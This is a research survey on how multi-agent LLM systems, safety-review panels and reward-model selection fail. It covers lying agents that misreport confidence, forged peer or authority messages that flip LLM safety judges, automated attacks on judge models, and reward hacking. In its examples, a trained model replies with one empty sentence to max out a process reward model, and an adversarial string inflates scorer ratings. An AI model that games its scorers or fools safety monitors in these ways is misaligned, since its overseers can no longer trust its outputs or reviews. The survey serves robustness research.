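In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested confidence-weighted voting against an agent that misreports its confidence. Their groups usually had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that gave a weak model's answers with a stated confidence of 1. They compared this voting rule with their own method, self-anchored consensus, in which agents ignore stated confidence and score every answer themselves.

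Each agent first writes an answer and gives it a score from 0 to 1. It then repeats the following steps for six rounds:

1. Receive the neighbors' answers and score each one.
2. Find the answers that score lower than its own, and discard up to F of the worst, where F is the number of unreliable neighbors to allow for.
3. Write a new answer after reading the remaining ones and their scores, with the option of keeping the old answer.

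The table shows the agents' average accuracy before and after the exchange in a fully connected network.

| Test | Agents | Confidence-weighted | Self-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition math problems | strong | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| | weak | 23% → 49% | 26% → 34% |
| MATH-500 | strong | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| | weak | 44% → 47% | 42% → 55% |
| 30 commonsense questions | strong | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
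| | weak | 72% → 17% | 77% → 80% |
| AIME 2025 competition | strong | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| | weak | 62% → 0% | 67% → 72% |

One lying agent among seven was enough to make the confidence-weighted system fail. On the AIME problems, every honest agent ended up with a wrong answer to every question.

Self-anchored consensus sets two conditions on which agents communicate. No reliable agent may have more than F unreliable neighbors, and weak agents count as unreliable. The network must also be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbors outside that group.

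In a fully connected network of seven agents, the smaller of two groups has at most three members, so each of them has at least four neighbors outside the group. This makes the network robust enough for F = 3, the value in these tests. It isn't robust enough for F = 4, because if the groups have three and four members, no agent has five neighbors outside its own group. The guarantee therefore covers only a minority of unreliable agents, even when every agent is connected to every other.

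Under these conditions, every answer that a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. Information can also spread from at least one agent to all the others through the remaining connections. Neither guarantee ensures that right answers score higher than wrong ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the scoring, and that an overconfident weak agent may discard its neighbors' correct answers.

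The comparison also favors self-anchored consensus, because the adversary relied mainly on a number that this method never uses. A harder test would use wrong answers written to score well with the other agents.

The exchange also may not always be worth having. In one test, four agents running GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries on problems from a student math tournament. All four had every answer right at the start, so an immediate vote would have been right every time. After six rounds of self-anchored consensus, their accuracy was 93%. With seven agents, the exchange takes 91 model calls, while a vote takes seven.

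### A false message that every reviewer sees

All the attacks described so far corrupt particular agents. An attacker who can write into a text that all the agents read doesn't have to corrupt any of them. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this on panels that decide whether content is unsafe. Six open-weight models judged items from six datasets, first alone and then after reading a message with the opinions of six invented peers. These peers either abstained or all gave the same wrong verdict. The panel flagged an item if at least four of its six members called it unsafe.

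These are the false-alarm rates on harmless items:

| What the reviewers saw | Average reviewer | Majority of six | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers who called it unsafe | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the false message, the panel flagged all 1,483 harmless items. When the reviewers judged alone, voting corrected many individual mistakes, although shared errors limited the benefit. The message pushed most reviewers' error rates far above one half, so voting added mistakes instead of correcting them.

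The last column shows that the change in the reviewers' error rates is enough to explain the result, without any unusual correlation. The reviewers still vote separately, but the same message has made nearly all of them unreliable at once.

Much of the damage occurred before anyone made a false claim. Asking the panel again with six abstaining peers in view doubled its false-alarm rate, from 21.6% to 43.0%. The effect extended beyond borderline items. On the three datasets where Hu and Qu checked this, 86% of the items that a reviewer had given the lowest possible severity score flipped to unsafe.

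The false alarms are wrong answers, but they don't let harmful content through. Peers had much less influence when they pushed reviewers toward "safe". Reviewers who disagreed with the peers adopted their verdict 75% of the time when it was "unsafe" and 17% of the time when it was "safe". When the peers wrongly called harmful items safe, the panel's miss rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

A message from one supposed senior authority was more dangerous than peer pressure. After reading it, one model cleared 99% of the harmful items it had correctly flagged, another cleared 76%, and two more cleared about a third each. The other two never changed their verdicts. If those changes were independent, a panel that had unanimously flagged an item would miss it about 44% of the time after reading the message. Peer pressure raised misses only slightly, but this rough estimate suggests that other kinds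 of message could raise them much more.

Newer models were not consistently better at resisting the false peer message. Among four proprietary OpenAI models, it changed all of GPT-3.5-turbo's correct verdicts on harmless items, 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1-mini's and 12% to 58% of GPT-5.4-mini's, depending on the dataset. In the one model with enough cases to measure, asking it to think independently afterwards restored less than half of the changed verdicts.

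Collecting the votes before anyone sees a shared discussion avoids the problem. If reviewers need to consult one another, a pipeline can use blind votes as a check. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) proposes this for judges that assess answers about images. If a quoted judgment contradicts the majority of the other judges' independent votes, the system discards the quote and returns to the judge's original verdict. An attacker has to corrupt a majority of those votes to get a forged quote accepted. The check can't help if the image or question is misleading, because the blind votes depend on those too.

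### Rules that read the reasoning

Some systems let a separate reader examine the candidates' reasoning and overrule the majority. This can raise the breakdown point above one half or push it far below. If the reader always recognizes correct reasoning, an attacker has to replace all N candidates, because one correct candidate is enough. But the breakdown point falls to 1/N if the attacker can write one wrong candidate that the reader prefers to every correct one.

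Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, reduce how much reasoning a language model has to assess at once. Their system splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing to form a tree. Wherever the tree branches, the model reads the steps leading up to the disagreement and the next few steps on each branch, then decides which branch has better support. They also train the model on pairs of correct and incorrect branches so that it doesn't simply prefer the more popular one.

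They tested it separately on questions where the majority was right and on questions where the majority was wrong but some minority was right.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge reading all the solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Auditing the tree | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

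AMC is a set of competition problems, and its percentages would fit samples as small as 11 or 12 questions.

Whether a reader improves on a vote depends on how common the two situations are. Suppose the majority is right on a share m of questions and only a minority is right on a share s. If the reader keeps a fraction k of the correct majorities and rescues a fraction r of the correct minorities, it beats the vote when

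s · r > m · (1 − k).

On GSM8K, auditing passes this test if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. The ordinary judge passes only if correct minorities are at least about one and a half times as common as correct majorities, which might happen under a coordinated attack but rarely otherwise. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, auditing improved accuracy over voting by about three percentage points.

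Another option is to overrule the majority only when there are strong signs that it is wrong. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The models ended up split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right in 175 of those cases. A small classifier then decided when to side with the dissenter. It used 22 features of the debate, such as how often the models changed their minds, whether the dissenter introduced new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated the reasoning on each side.

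The classifier overruled the majority 48 times, correctly in 39 cases and wrongly in nine, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided by itself, it overruled the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

The classifier's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they used to calculate the reported results. With the best single threshold for all benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points.

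The wrong answers in both experiments were ordinary mistakes that nobody had planted or written to convince the reader. This matters particularly for the classifier, since a corrupted agent can easily stick to its position and keep introducing new arguments. In six of the nine wrong changes, an honestly mistaken dissenter had behaved much like a correct one. If an attacker can reliably imitate that behavior, one corrupted agent in three is enough to overturn a correct majority, whereas under a plain vote the attacker needs two.

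Where a program can check answers by calculation, it is less likely than a language model that reads arguments to accept a wrong answer that is argued persuasively. Both can select a correct answer only if the candidates include one.

### Attackers who adapt

An experiment tests only one or a few attacks, while a breakdown point describes the worst case. A rule that withstands the tested attacks might still fail against others with the same number of corrupted agents. The certificates for retrieved passages don't have this limitation.

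The planted agents in these studies followed a strategy chosen in advance. The private advice in *The Consensus Trap* stayed the same when a clean agent corrected the shared solution, and the adversary in the self-anchored tests didn't try to find out which wrong answers the others would score highly. A real attacker could watch how the system responds, target questions with small margins, and keep the attempts that work.

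In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) attacked judge models with an automated search that repeatedly varies an attack text in response to the results. The attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against one small judge model. Using a committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%, though an attack tuned against the whole committee might do better. At a 19.3% success rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

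## Experiments that increase search against an imperfect scorer

Best-of-N and tree search resemble an automated attack because they try many texts and keep whatever scores highest. They can therefore select texts that the scorer rates too highly, even when nobody is attacking. Experiments on this effect keep the language model and scorer fixed while increasing the number of candidates, beam width or search depth, then check whether accuracy rises with the score.

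A higher top score is only weak evidence that more search produced a better answer, because the highest of 100 scores is on average higher than the highest of 10, even if the scores are pure noise.

Researchers usually generate one large pool of answers per question and calculate best-of-N results for every N from it. Suppose a pool holds five answers that are, from lowest score to highest, wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. One random answer is right 40% of the time. The higher-scoring answer is right in five of the ten possible pairs, so best-of-2 is right 50% of the time. Best-of-3 is right 40% of the time, best-of-4 20%, and best-of-5 0%.

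### Best-of-N on math problems

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K with up to 8,192 candidates, drawn from about 20,000 responses per question. With their smallest reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the selected response's score kept rising. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from a single response to best-of-8,192, with columns for the reward model's parameter count.

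| Language model | 1.4 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single response for all four language models. The three larger reward models still gave gains, so a large N was not enough to cause a loss. The table compares only N = 1 and N = 8,192, so accuracy may have peaked somewhere in between in some of these cases too.

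Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for one question to see why a good scorer can withstand so much search. The largest reward model gave its highest score to a correct response. On such a question, once the set of candidates is large enough to include that response, adding more cannot hurt.

The pessimistic method turned the losses with the smallest reward model into gains of up to 5%. With the largest reward model, it gained less than best-of-N for all four language models, even at its best setting. The difference was clearest for Mistral-7B, at 53% against 64% for best-of-N.

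### Fewer declines in a wider test

Gui and colleagues found that such declines were rare. In their own test, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH-500, and four reward models scored them. None of the eight combinations of benchmark and reward model showed a statistically clear decline up to N = 256. In seven of them, measured accuracy peaked before N = 256 but then fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. On GSM8K, the peaks came between 12 and 24 candidates.

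They did find a clear decline when they gave the reward models only the answer, without the question. With one of the four models, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256. The decline mostly disappeared when they restored the usual conversation format and put a placeholder where the question had been. The unfamiliar format therefore probably caused more of the decline than the missing question did.

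They also used public sets of 32 answers per question, covering five tasks and 13 reward models. The six combinations in which the top-scored eighth was worse than average all came from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programs. Only one showed a clear rise and fall, with a peak at N = 2 and a loss of 5.9 points by N = 32. In three others, selection reduced performance from the second candidate onward, by 8 to 17 points at N = 32. The last two had smaller declines that could be due to chance.

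These six scorers were poor overall, not just at the top of the ranking. Given a right program and a wrong one, they scored the right one higher only 39% to 54% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem. The wrong programs with the highest scores tended to be longer than other wrong programs, and were more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation.

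The outcome also depended on which model wrote the programs. With one reward model, the top-scored programs were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, and 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did.

The quality of the scorers probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In Huang and colleagues' data, replacing the smallest reward model with a larger one removed the loss. The range of N also matters, because a larger search can reach rarer errors. The winner of 256 candidates typically comes from about the top 0.4% of the ranking, and the winner of 8,192 from about the top 0.01%.

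Gui and colleagues also sampled more conservatively, excluding the least likely words at each step. This may have removed some of the strange responses that a reward model is most likely to misjudge. They counted a decline only if it was statistically clear, which leaves out small ones. Neither study separates the effects of these last three differences.

### Robot movements scored for safety

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* describes one of the few experiments that measure both safety and success. A robot-control model proposes up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scores each one for safety and for progress on the task. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator. In some runs, its object positions were off by about 10 centimeters, and in others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly. The table averages over 60 cases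 and all three kinds of error.

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 75 candidates, faulty simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Safety rule violated | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Selection with a faulty simulator was still slightly better than no selection, but the simulator's errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and about four fifths of the reduction in violations.

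The researchers also picked out cases where the effect was strong. In one, where the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% of attempts with five candidates to 80% with 50. The robot completed the task every time, so measuring only task success would have missed the problem. Each figure comes from only ten attempts.

They also tried a stricter rule that rejects every movement the faulty simulator predicts to be unsafe. When object positions were misjudged, this rule still selected 95 unsafe movements with five candidates and 161 with 75 candidates. The simulator had predicted that these movements were safe, so no rule that relies only on its predictions can exclude them.

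The same thing could happen with text if a safety filter misses some harmful answers, because a larger set of candidates will contain more harmful answers that pass the filter and score well. But the percentages don't carry over, because the researchers chose the size of the errors and tested only in simulation. The robot also makes up to 40 selections per attempt, and one bad choice can spoil the attempt. That makes its situation closer to tree search than to best-of-N on text, which makes only one selection.

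### Guided search compared with independent samples

Tree search is supposed to use computation better than independent sampling because it drops bad starts early. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested this on GSM8K and MATH with two 7-billion-parameter models. It compared beam search with an equal number of independently sampled solutions by measuring coverage, or pass@N, which counts a question as solved if at least one finished solution is right.

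On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led independent sampling by more than 20% when each method produced a single solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5%. On MATH, the search used a scorer trained to predict whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. Independent sampling overtook this search at four solutions and led by about 20% at 32. Both searches also used far more computation than sampling, because they generated eight continuations for every partial solution they kept.

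Search trailed furthest on the hardest problems, where it should help most. With the second scorer and 32 solutions, the gap was 3% on the easiest level of MATH and 24% on the hardest. The gap on the hardest level grew to 33% when neither the language model nor the scorer had trained on problems of that difficulty.

Yu and colleagues investigated why searches failed by completing partial solutions several times to see which could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had written viable partial solutions at some step, but the search had dropped all of them. In the rest, the model had written none. Generating more candidates for the first step gave more questions at least one viable candidate, but the search was hardly more likely to keep one, and in some tests it was less likely. The theory of beam search predicts this failure.

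Coverage overstates how well independent sampling performs, because a pipeline that returns one answer still has to pick the right solution from the 32. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) instead compares the accuracy of final answers, using one model with 7 billion parameters, its matching process reward model, and 23 sets of math problems.

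| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, four partial solutions kept | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, six continuations per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight solutions right | 79.8% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were too small to be statistically clear, but the tree searches generated much more text. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution found so far, relies most heavily on early scores and did far worse. Giving greedy search 20 continuations per step instead of six did not improve its accuracy, which was 71.2%.

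The last row shows that the model often wrote a right answer that the scorer failed to pick. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a sound early step can still lead to a wrong answer. Best-of-N can use the more reliable late scores, while most tree searches have to rely on the early ones.

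Maximin search is meant to make up for unreliable scores by keeping dissimilar partial solutions. Joo and Klabjan report that it improved on ordinary guided search by 17–35% on average, without retraining. Ordinary guided search often fails to beat best-of-N, so their comparison with a wider range of methods is more informative. Maximin search beat all of them, including ones that score only finished solutions, in 14 of 16 settings, while a simpler method did at least as well in the other two. It therefore seems to make up for some of the scores' unreliability.

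### Testing the scorers directly

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited solutions to math problems and measured how the edits changed the scores given by two process reward models. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made the solution invalid or separated it from its question. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
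|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers correctly ignored changes in wording and penalized changed numbers, so Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that they detect fluency instead of checking reasoning is too strong. Skywork was much worse than Qwen at detecting unfounded assumptions. The figures for unrelated questions are uncertain, because Tiwari and colleagues report elsewhere that Skywork reliably lowers these scores by about 0.8 and Qwen mostly misses the mismatch.

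An average score change can hide the errors that matter most to a search. When Tiwari and colleagues added an unfounded assumption to solutions, the Qwen scorer usually either cut the score by the full point or hardly changed it. If every cut had been either a full point or zero, an average change of −0.78 would mean that 22% of the flawed solutions kept their full score. Among five such solutions, the chance that at least one kept its full score would be about 71%, and best-of-N would favor that one.

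Some added assumptions do little harm, though. In a published example, the solution assumes for no reason that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues with the same calculation. A scorer that doesn't penalize this is lenient but may still score the answer correctly.

### Training against a scorer

Training a model to get high scores puts much more pressure on a scorer than selection does. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely, while training has no such limit and can turn a very rare output into the usual one. Training results therefore show a scorer's flaws, but they don't show how often those flaws would affect selection with a fixed model.

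Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2024 AIME problems, using only a process reward model's scores. With a small Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. The model had learned to reply with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen scorer checks for the first wrong step, and this reply contains none.

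The model could solve hardly any of these problems before training, so the experiment shows that scores can rise without any learning, not that training ruined a capable model.

They then reworded the solutions of the model trained with the Skywork scorer, and the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The score before training was 0.25, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. Little of the rest can have come from better mathematics, because accuracy was so low. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores from a larger Skywork scorer, so a test on ordinary solutions may not reveal a weakness that will appear in training.

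*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which a program can calculate exactly how good an answer is. A model had to cite the features of a request that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. One of the flawed scorers checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones.

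After training, this scorer rated the explanations 0.94 on average, but their true quality had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact score raised true quality to 0.87. The flawed scorer led to worse explanations than the exact one in all ten repeat runs, though the size of the gap varied.

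### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In most of the accuracy figures for math, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. For the baker's problem, a model might write 6 × 14 = 74, then 74 − 50 = 34, then 34 + 20 = 54. The two errors cancel, so the solution counts as correct.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. They counted a solution as a false positive if it reached the right answer but skipped an essential step, used faulty logic, miscalculated or misunderstood the problem. The checkers could ignore slips that didn't affect the answer.

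False positives occurred with general and mathematical models, on benchmarks of varying difficulty, and with both best-of-N and tree search. Generating more candidates did not significantly reduce their frequency. They are also hard to filter out automatically, because GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at finding the flawed solutions that people had identified.

Wang and colleagues found that false positives distort coverage more than other measures, because a question counts as solved if even one solution reaches the right answer. If a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning 2% of the time, there is a 48% chance that at least one of 32 independent solutions will do so. False positives may therefore have exaggerated the advantage of independent sampling in Yu and colleagues' tests, since a search that extends only a few partial solutions produces similar attempts and has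 fewer separate chances of a false positive.

A false positive is a failure only if the set B of bad outputs includes it. It doesn't harm someone who only needs to know how many rolls are left, but if an engineer reuses the method with other numbers, the errors may no longer cancel.

### Failure rates and the worst case

Increasing N makes best-of-N more likely to return an answer that the scorer overrates, but the share of overrated answers among the candidates stays about the same. These experiments therefore measure how often a scorer's natural errors make selection fail, not how much damage the same number of false scores could do if someone placed them deliberately.

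In ordinary use, clear declines under best-of-N seem uncommon unless the scorer is weak for the task. But the six bad combinations out of 65 are a poor estimate of how common declines are, because all six used the same 507 programming questions and the same answers and so are far from independent. Most of the language models in these experiments were also small, and stronger ones may make different mistakes. For guided search, Yu and colleagues found a loss of coverage at large sample sizes with every model and benchmark they tested.

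A selection rule can work very well in ordinary use and still be easy to break. Best-of-8,192 with the largest reward model raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 64%, but planting a single wrong answer with the top score would have made it select that answer.

Another test by Tiwari and colleagues shows that natural errors can be far from the worst case. They used the internal workings of the small Skywork scorer to find a 100-token string that raises the scores of flawed solutions. Adding it to eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition raised their average score from 0.31 to 0.92. A language model would almost never write that string by chance, so a test that only increases N would miss it. The same kind of search raised scores only slightly with the larger Skywork scorer and lowered them with the Qwen scorer, though effective strings may still exist for both.
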